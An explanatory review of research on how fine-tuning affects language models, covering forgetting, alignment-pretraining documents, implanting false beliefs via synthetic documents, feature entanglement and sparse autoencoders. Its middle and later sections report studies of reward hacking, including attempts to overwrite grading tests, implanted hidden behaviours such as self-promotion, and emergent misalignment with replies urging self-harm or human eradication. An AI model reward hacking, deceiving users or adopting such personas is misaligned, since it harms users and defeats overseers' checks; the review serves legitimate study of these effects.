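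Replay works less well when the model has no storage capacity left. Transformers store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold about 12 to 24 million bits. Marek and colleagues trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one got worse at English with every improvement in Spanish.

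The other factor is the learning rate used in fine-tuning. A low rate reduces forgetting, but the number of steps needed to learn the new material rises in inverse proportion, and lowering the rate below a certain point brings no further benefit. Replay allows a high rate without the usual forgetting. LoRA, the usual choice for implanting beliefs, did not reduce forgetting in one test, where a model with 205 million weights that was trained on mathematics through LoRA learned less and forgot more than one trained with full fine-tuning.

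None of these experiments tests whether replay would preserve a single taught claim. Replaying self-generated text should protect English grammar very well, because every sample uses it. It may do little to preserve the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, because an unprompted model seldom writes about cakes. A developer who wants that claim to last would probably have to add cake documents to the replay data.

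### What teaching a concept does to older abilities

Training on new material can also damage the model's existing abilities. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* when they taught models the biographies of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. Standard SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions about these invented authors from 53.5% to 83.5%. But the model's scores on four general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average, and by 19.6 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

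Their remedy, FINCH, changes only the learning rate. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the forgetting in one step is at most

C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where L is the loss on the current batch and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term dominates when η is small. Setting η = κ/√L, with κ a constant, keeps that term the same at every step. Training then moves slowly while the new material is surprising and speeds up as the model learns it. In the invented cake figures, the token 450 had a loss of 4.6 at the start and about 0.1 once its probability reached 0.90, so a batch made up only of such tokens would end with a learning rate more than six times the initial one. Real batches vary less, because most of their tokens are easy to predict, and FINCH also smooths the loss over recent batches and caps the rate.

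| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Accuracy on the authors | Average change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5% | 0 |
| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| Skipping surprising tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Skipping low-probability tokens during training preserves old abilities because it teaches the model very little. The skipped tokens would include an invented author's name and birthplace, since the model gives these a low probability before it is trained on them. Across two models and three kinds of material, FINCH reduced the total drop in general benchmark scores from 61.9 points to 3.9.

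FINCH also limited the damage to truthfulness that Gekhman and colleagues associated with learning unknown facts. On TruthfulQA, which offers common misconceptions as wrong answers, the model lost 13.9 points after standard SFT and 2.6 after FINCH. Both methods made the model's stated confidence less accurate, but the decline was smaller with FINCH.

The proof behind FINCH assumes plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient produces a larger step, but the experiments used a version of Adam, which largely removes that connection. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The schedule may work mainly because it takes small steps early on. The experiments included no model with more than 8 billion weights.

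Much larger losses appear in models trained heavily for one kind of task. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular downloads specialised in mathematics or coding, and the researchers had trained the other three to estimate nutrition from descriptions of meals. On average, the fine-tuned models scored 33.2 points lower on general abilities. For example, a nutrition model replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate count.

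Their remedy changes neither model. The fine-tuned model answers the query. The parent then receives the query, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the parents averaged 11.3%, the fine-tuned models 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. Over all the tests, the combination kept 92.0% of what fine-tuning had gained and recovered 94.2% of what it had lost. It could also use new and recovered abilities together, such as estimating the nutrition in a meal accurately and replying in the user's own language. The fine-tuned models almost never replied in the user's language.

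Every reply now requires two models, which makes the system more expensive to run. False beliefs pose a more basic problem. The parent's weights still encode that cakes bake at 350°F, its instructions are to look for errors, and it receives the concept only as text in a prompt. Tang and colleagues tested skills whose results the parent could use, not claims it would reject. The method protects old abilities by keeping new knowledge out of the weights that hold them, so the parent does not learn the concept as deeply as training was supposed to make it.

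### Documents added before post-training

If post-training tends to overwrite what a model learned just before it, teaching a concept earlier and with more text might help. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest open test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well, while for others the AI systems in the documents behave badly. They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

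Before post-training, the control model chose the misaligned action on 45% of questions related to the documents, and the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose it on 9%. On questions from a textbook that was not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% for the control and 6% for the document-trained model. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the control chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the document-trained model 9%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, a retention of about 69% by the formula above. This estimate is rough because the prompts differed between the two measurements.

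The effect of the bad examples didn't last in the same way. Before post-training, documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training those models behaved better than the control. An effect can therefore change direction during post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to more bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

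Inserting the documents late worked nearly as well as inserting them throughout. Models that read 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models that read about 11 times as many tokens from the start. Inserting them late saves considerable money, since each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $60,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The document-trained models scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven benchmarks of other abilities, but the researchers ran each condition only once, so part of that difference may be chance.

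Their post-training left out the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that current models go through. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added it. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues. They trained a second copy on the misaligned documents and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

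On the original scenario questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. On the textbook questions, the differences were smaller still. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on most of the seven tests of chat behaviour. Both did as well as the control or better, and the model trained on misaligned documents did best on one test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted over many steps, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved.

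These results conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues found a lasting effect on questions close to their documents, and so did OpenAI. OpenAI found no consistent effect on realistic chat and multi-step tasks, but Tice and colleagues did not test these because their models were too weak. OpenAI's negative result may not be about durability, since a value that never spread from written scenarios to realistic tasks would give the same final scores as one that spread and then faded. Running the realistic tests before and after post-training would distinguish these cases.

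An earlier Anthropic experiment did measure open-ended behaviour at both points. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained base models on documents claiming either that Claude always exploits flaws in its reward or that it never does. The documents discussed this behaviour without giving examples of it. Training a version of Claude Haiku on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking on test tasks from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training on the second set lowered it to 2.9%. The first set also raised the rate of explicit reasoning about maximising reward from 0.1% to 4.5%.

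Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code started at only 0.09% and fell to zero or nearly zero. Subtler effects, such as agreeing with a user's politics, often survived in a weaker form. More of them survived reinforcement learning than supervised training. The researchers think this is because supervised training uses text from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own text.

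Another test suggests that some of what disappeared was only suppressed. After supervised training for helpfulness, all the models showed very little reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues then trained them in a toy environment that accepted reward hacks as correct. Every model began to hack more, but those that had read the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Earlier training on documents also affected later learning in *Shallow Beliefs*, where document-trained models learned to hack faster.

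#### The animal-welfare study

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the format of the training text affects how long a value lasts. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associate good outcomes with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. They then trained both on ordinary chat data unrelated to animals. They tested the models with 26 open-ended questions, and another model judged whether each answer met criteria such as avoiding needless harm.

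| Unrelated chat examples seen | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study, document training produced a much higher score at first, and some of that lead remained after 2,500 examples. But the document-trained model lost 29 points over that stretch while the other lost nothing, and by 5,000 examples there was no significant difference between them. They conclude that document training was the more robust of the two, which is a broader claim than their figures support.

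Both scores also rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although the data had nothing to do with animals. General practice at answering questions evidently improves performance on this test. The experiment had no copy given only the same chat training, so the retention formula can't be applied and nobody can say how much compassion was left in either model. The two models also learned from very different amounts of text about compassion. The document-trained model learned from 5.12 million tokens, and the other from 0.19 million because only the answers counted towards the loss.

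#### Comparing stage, dose and test

| Study | Text about the concept | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens, throughout base training | 2.15 million chats, then preference pairs | 25-point gap on two-option questions |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens, midtraining | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning | Small gap on the same questions, no consistent gap on realistic tasks |
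| Hu and colleagues | 92 or 150 million tokens, three passes, after pretraining | Supervised or reinforcement learning, separately | Weak traces of the subtler behaviours |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5 million tokens, finished assistant | 2,500 to 5,000 chats | No significant lead over questions and answers |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they taught compassion to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues began with a base model. The training stage may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model in another experiment and ordinary supervised training still lowered the compassion score sharply.

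The amount of training text is a better candidate explanation, since it varies a thousandfold across the table. But it doesn't explain the OpenAI result as easily. Tice and colleagues got a lasting effect from 500 million tokens late in training, not much more than OpenAI used, although OpenAI's model may well have needed more text to change.

The kind of later training also seems to matter. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that post-training for helpfulness degrades the compassion for animals that a model learned in midtraining, while post-training on code preserves it. This held with two datasets and with both supervised and reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that later training suppresses whatever its own examples lack. A model trained to give short, obliging answers to everyday questions may learn to leave animals out, while training on Python teaches it nothing about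 the subject either way. If so, OpenAI's post-training on mathematics and code should have weakened the values taught earlier only slightly, and the missing effects there are more likely because those values never carried over to realistic tasks.

The difference between the tests is probably the main reason the results differ. Tice and colleagues asked the model to choose among actions that included an aligned one. One of the animal-welfare questions is a request for help scheduling a pesticide spray. It doesn't mention animals, so the model has to raise the subject itself. A modest change in the style of the model's answers could lower its score on the animal-welfare questions without affecting its score on Tice and colleagues' test. However, the effects of training can last even on tasks unlike the training text. Baines and colleagues describe the evidence on this question as mixed, but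 their positive cases include a study in which training on documents about a constitution improved behaviour on multi-step tasks, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh propose that values taught through documents may have to be deliberately preserved during later training. The obvious way to do this is to mix some of the documents into each later stage, as replay does for older abilities, but none of these studies tried it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* instead trains an earlier checkpoint on the documents and transfers what that checkpoint learned to the finished assistant, so the concept does not have to go through post-training. Any training after the transfer could still weaken the concept.

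## How a taught concept becomes entangled with others

Teaching a model a concept also changes things the developer didn't mean to change. Researchers call this entanglement, but they use the word for at least three different problems, and measuring one isn't enough to assess the others.

Overlap occurs in the model's activations. If the direction for hot ovens isn't at right angles to the direction for burnt food, a change along one also changes the reading along the other. Leakage occurs in the model's behaviour, when it mentions the 450°F claim, or acts on something it learned along with the claim, where that isn't relevant. Binding is a link between the claim and the context in which the model learned it. If every training document has the same breathless tone, the model may produce the claim mainly in conversations that share the tone.

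Overlap, leakage and binding can each occur without the others. Two overlapping features do little harm if they are almost never active together, because later layers can filter out a faint false reading. Leakage can occur without overlap, since training could raise the score of the token 450 by the same amount in every context, regardless of which directions the model uses to represent cakes. If a model learns to mention a claim only after the marker string that Slocum and colleagues put before their documents, the claim is bound to the marker and doesn't leak.

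### Superposition

Vectors of n numbers can point in at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than n features by letting their directions overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. The number of features a network kept, and their arrangement, depended on how often the features were active. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

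Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so their directions have a cosine (the dot product of two directions of length 1) of 0.31, while corners further apart have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and −0.81 along each of the other two. The network can remove the unwanted readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only the active feature, at 0.69.

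Suppose two features are active together and a third, inactive feature lies between them. Each active feature has a reading of only 0.19, because the other partly cancels it, while the inactive one has a reading of 0.62. The same clean-up then removes both active features and leaves the inactive one. This is an extreme case of what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together, which is why their networks packed features together only when the features were sparse.

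The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a larger network with thousands of dimensions per layer could hold a vast number of features with little overlap between any two.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks. Superposition would explain why single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this can happen without it. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Their survey therefore defines superposition by the overlap between the features' directions and by whether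 a decoder can still recover each feature. That is hard to check in a trained model, because researchers usually don't know what its features are.

Shi and colleagues also describe a case where two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, although a purely linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. But the features can't be changed independently, because pushing the activation towards one moves it away from the other.

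### Measuring overlap

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure how entangled a feature is by its overlap with its closest neighbour:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. They take the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. When N features share M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound limits how low the largest of these values can be:

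maxᵢ Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

In their toy experiment, a small transformer had to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions, so the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. In the trained networks, the average entanglement of the ordinary features was about 0.8, well above the bound. A little of the gap is unavoidable, since 12 directions in 4 dimensions can't reach the bound (the best arrangement gives 0.5), but most of it comes from how the networks arranged the features.

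The bound applies only to the most entangled feature. Three directions spaced 60° apart in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. Moving them to 0°, 80° and 100° lowers the first one's entanglement to 0.17 but raises that of the other two to 0.94. When the number of dimensions is fixed, making one feature easier to isolate tends to make the others more entangled.

Steering along one feature also changes the readings of features that overlap with it. Suppose a developer adds a step of length 10 along vᵢ. The reading along a neighbour with a cosine of 0.43 changes by 10 × 0.43 = 4.3, and with a cosine of 0.8 it changes by 8. If the neighbour's readings normally range from 0 to 5, a change of 4.3 is enough to raise a reading from 0 to near the top of that range. The developer can't avoid this by choosing a different direction, because the other eleven features span all four dimensions, so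 every direction overlaps with at least one of them.

The four-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√M. For a layer with 1,024 dimensions and an assumed million features, it is about 0.03, so the same step has to change a neighbour's reading by only 0.3. Many small overlaps can still add up, but in a large model, lack of room makes only a small overlap between any two features unavoidable. A large overlap is more likely to mean that the two features are related, or that training never required the model to separate them.

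Wang and Sun, who gave the earlier formula for the share of one concept's update that carries over to another's, regard such shared structure as harmful only during learning. At other times, it can make storage and retrieval more efficient. Steering is an exception because it changes activations after training.

### Rare features and toxic text

Li and colleagues used their toy network to test whether a feature becomes less entangled when it appears more often in the training data. The features were short repeating sequences from three simple generators. They reduced one generator's share of the text by different amounts and trained ten networks on each mixture. When that generator's sequences were rare, their directions overlapped heavily with those of other features. As the sequences became more common, their entanglement fell sharply towards 0.8, the level of the ordinary features, so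 extra data made them about as distinct as the rest but no more so.

The researchers then looked at toxicity, which developers commonly filter out of training text. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. They fitted probes to each attention head to distinguish toxic from harmless statements. With 25% 4chan text, average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads reached a high accuracy. The increase in highly accurate heads matters more than the small average gain because the researchers steered only the 30 best heads.

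As the share of 4chan text in the training data increased, the unsteered models wrote more toxic text. The steered models wrote less at first, but more once the share passed a certain point. Training a model on more toxic text can therefore make it easier to steer away from writing such text. It is less certain that lower entanglement is the reason. In Olmo-1B, the researchers measured probe accuracy instead of the cosines they had measured in the toy network, and a probe can become more accurate because a feature has become stronger, even if the feature is just as entangled with others.

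This finding applies only partly to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of network from scratch, so the directions formed together. A model already has its directions when fine-tuning begins, and a low-rank update can change them in only a limited number of ways. The toy experiment also raised a rare feature only to an ordinary frequency, while synthetic document finetuning takes a claim from absent to half or more of the training text. The finding applies better to documents added in pretraining or midtraining.

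In fine-tuning, more text about a concept may make a model mention it too often, even if it may also help the model represent the concept separately. When Slocum and colleagues reduced their corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000, models brought up the implanted claim much less, though they also believed it less.

### Claims that turn up in other conversations

Salience, or how readily a model brings up a taught claim, is the most visible form of leakage. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval from an expert committee. Its approval was actually controversial, and the drug was later withdrawn.

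The researchers tested salience by asking questions on closely related topics, on distant topics, and on unrelated matters phrased with words likely to trigger the claim. They counted any mention of the drug or the committee vote, whether accurate or not. When asked how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, a trained model gave Relyvrio as a recent example and quoted the invented benefit. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it suggested a doctor character whose sister had died of ALS and who was reviewing the Relyvrio results.

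Models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned the claim much more often than the original model did, even when answering questions only distantly related to it. Models trained with the standard recipe, which includes a marker and ordinary web text, still mentioned it more than the original did.

The leakage seems to happen because nearly every training document is about the claim, so the model can lower its loss by expecting the claim everywhere, even before it has read anything that points to it. Suppose that training raises the score of "Relyvrio" by 6.9 in every context, which multiplies its odds by about 1,000. At some point in an answer about drugs for rare diseases, its probability might rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. In an answer about careers in health policy, it might rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, which no ordinary test would detect. With these invented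 figures, a uniform shift looks like leakage that fades with distance from the topic. Slocum and colleagues also found that training had shifted the model's average activations on ordinary web text towards the implanted claim, as expected if this explanation is right.

The researchers then told trained models that someone had recently fine-tuned them on false information and asked what it was. Some models named the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when told the information was true. The answers therefore show that the topic was prominent, not that the models had recognised a falsehood.

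### Telling real things from invented ones

Leakage can also take the form of a general rule. Synthetic documents often mention companies, people and products that don't exist, and treat them all as real. A model can lower its loss on such documents by learning about each invented name, but it can also learn that unfamiliar names refer to real things.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues designed a test for this in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They give the model a question such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" with the beginning of an answer, "It is". They then compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

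p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They average this over several wordings and system prompts. The separation is the mean for real things minus the mean for fictional or invented ones, so it is 1 for a model that always distinguishes the two groups and 0 for a model that can't.

Sutradhar and Roger ran the test on the original Qwen3-8B, on their 25 models trained on one false fact each, and on the shared model that takes its facts from the prompt. They used 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, and matched each with a real thing of the same type.

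| Model | p for real things | p for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Facts given in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

All of the loss comes from the models treating invented things as real. They remained as confident as before about real things, and they still recognised most famous fiction, such as Hogwarts. The shared model probably did better because training mainly taught it to rely on what the prompt contained, and its chat examples may also have helped.

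Nutter and colleagues found much larger losses when they used synthetic documents to give Qwen3-14B hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself. Average separation between real and made-up things fell from 87.4 to 31.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The probability that the trained models assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. When the researchers implanted ordinary false claims in the same model, separation fell only to 67.4, so the damage depends heavily on what the documents contain.

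In their answers, the Qwen models with hidden behaviours had become more credulous about made-up things. A truth probe on their activations also showed a weaker separation between real and made-up things, but mostly because real things scored lower, falling from 76% to 60%, while made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

The training also affected the models' preferences. The researchers asked the models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a probability P to each choice, and averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs. The average is 0 for a model that chooses at random and 1 for a model that always makes the same choice. It fell from 0.653 to 0.334 in Qwen3-14B, so on an average pair the model went from choosing its favoured item 83% of the time to 67%. Its preferences had become less consistent, which is different from gaining new preferences that a developer might want.

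Teaching a model a belief does not always have these side effects. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a model on documents about animal welfare during midtraining, before post-training. It believed in the entities from those documents as firmly as a model that had read them after post-training, but its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 points above the control's. The midtrained model also expressed the taught value less strongly, so part of the difference may be because the documents affected it less. The researchers suspect that documents added late interfere with what the model learned in post-training.

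### Style and situation

A model learns whatever in its training text helps it predict the next token, including how the documents present a claim. The synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues, for example, contained words of surprise. When the researchers asked trained models whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted one. The question doesn't mention the subjects of the implanted beliefs, such as ovens or drugs, so the style of the documents had become a cue for their content.

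Situations can be cues too. Sutradhar and Roger trained versions of their shared model at three learning rates. Within 64 steps, all three treated facts in the prompt's tag as true equally often. Without the tag, the version with the lowest rate behaved like the untrained model, while the other two still asserted false facts. The same documents had produced a concept that was bound to the tag at the lowest learning rate but leaked at the two higher ones. Testing only with the tag would not have revealed this difference.

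### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a narrow lesson with broad effects is emergent misalignment, discussed earlier as a consequence of reward hacking. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, by accident according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code and then asked them about subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the replies from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity.

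*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments in which training on neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational material produced the effect. The educational examples contained the same vulnerable code but gave the assistant an innocent reason to write it. Without that context, the models had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would give such answers.

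Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. When Nutter and colleagues repeated the medical and financial experiments on Qwen3-14B, 15% and 17% of the answers to eight harmless questions were misaligned. Harmless training data can have a similar effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on outdated bird names changed the identity that a model took on.

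These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Most studies use a small set of questions and have another model score the answers, and the rate can change substantially with a different judge or threshold. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, and applied it to eight models and thirteen training sets. They left out questions from the training domain and compared most fine-tuned models with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in different ways, so a single rate can't show which kinds of misconduct a narrow lesson has spread to.

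#### Why it spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model to represent many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports some of the most direct evidence. The researchers found that four unrelated domains of bad behaviour share a small set of directions in the model's activations before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and the rate rose with the strength of the addition.

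They also removed the same directions from the weight gradient, which left misalignment at 26.6%. This counts against the simpler explanation that the gradient for the narrow task happens to fall on weights that also serve other behaviour. The overlap also differs from the crowding in the toy networks. The four domains share directions because bad medical advice and insecure code have something in common that would be useful to represent even in a model with unlimited room.

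In the same work, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. This resembles the finding that varied documents made the cake claim more useful in new tasks. If the examples have only the assistant's character in common, the model learns to apply that character elsewhere. The variety that helps a model learn a fact deeply may therefore also help an unintended lesson spread.

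A model should be able to learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Soligo and colleagues found that the broader change is the easier solution for the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for narrower solutions. They found no strong case where a model fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

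Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on training and test questions in overlapping ways. This similarity could explain why the damage varies between questions. It is compatible with the persona account, since two questions may produce similar activations partly because the same character would answer both.

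There is also evidence against a single direction for bad character. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction for each of several training domains and found them nearly at right angles to one another, whereas Soligo and colleagues had reported cosines above 0.8. The newer paper studied models that became misaligned after training on good data, so a different mechanism may be involved. Its results still show that training in several domains can produce misalignment without one shared direction behind it.

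Domingues and colleagues consider the question open. Some researchers explain the effect by a persona, others by the intent that the data implies, and others by the training process. Each group has used different data and models. The persona account has the advantage of support from experiments that both prevented and produced the effect. The intent account may describe what activates the persona rather than compete with the persona account, given what happened when the insecure code came with an educational purpose.

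Misalignment can also become tied to the context where the model learned it. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments that diluted the bad data, followed it with harmless training, or used inoculation prompting. The resulting models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. Developers checking for leakage therefore need to test prompts that resemble the training text as well as unrelated questions.

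## Why the learned features are hard to inspect

An auditor who has never seen a model's training text can't write prompts that resemble it, so they have to examine the model itself to find out what it learned. This involves three tasks of increasing difficulty. Detection means establishing that someone trained the model on a subject, such as baking. Recovery means finding out what the training taught, such as an oven temperature of 450°F. Localisation means finding the feature that represents the claim, precisely enough to change it without disturbing anything else.

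### From weight changes to dictionaries

The obvious place to look is the difference between the weights before and after training. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each with seven large weight matrices, so LoRA adapters on all of them make 560 separate changes. At rank 64, that is 35,840 pairs of input and output directions. The pairs aren't even unique, because for any invertible r × r matrix R

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

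The right-hand side describes the same change to the model using different pairs. At rank 1, only the choice of scale remains free, but there are still 560 pairs, and the claim may depend on many of them acting together.

Activations are easier to study, because the effects of all the earlier layers add up in one vector per token. But if features are in superposition, a single vector mixes many of them. The usual tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE) mentioned earlier. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE approximates each activation x as

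x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of unit i in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that unit is active, and c is a constant vector. A small network computes the strengths, setting any negative ones to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many units at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest dictionary had 34 million units. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some units responded to recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

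A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model's activations should have no unit for a claim implanted later by fine-tuning, because the claim was not in those activations. It can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations only from the units it already has, such as units for cakes, ovens and heat if the claim is about baking. Whatever those units can't capture ends up in the reconstruction error.

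This argument has exceptions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers ran the same dictionary on a model before and after it became misaligned, searched about 1,000 of the units that changed most, and found the relevant personas. This probably worked because fine-tuning had strengthened a kind of character the original model already represented. The dictionary is less likely to already have a unit for a new fact about oven temperatures.

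### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model may give the claim its own unit, but the features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 units each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They found similar disagreement in three models and several SAE designs. TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest units, was less stable than the older design that uses a sparsity penalty.

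Researchers often measure this stability by matching each unit in one dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the other and averaging the cosines:

S = (1/F) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

where F is the number of units in the first dictionary. The order of the units doesn't matter, and a score of 1 means that every unit has an exact match. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this measure and attributes part of the instability to freedom in how an SAE's two halves fit together. The method it proposes improves stability for both SAE designs.

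The disagreement may be less serious than the 30% figure suggests. If a model represents an implanted claim in a plane (a two-dimensional part of activation space), one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest match, but both pairs describe the same plane. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a controlled synthetic model, where SAEs reliably recovered the space but not the individual directions. In real models, they found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms.

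Either pair of directions works for detecting baking, but not for changing one aspect of the claim, because adding the second SAE's first direction changes both of the first SAE's readings. The unit for a claim that almost never appears in ordinary text may well be unstable too, unless the SAE's training data includes plenty of text about it.

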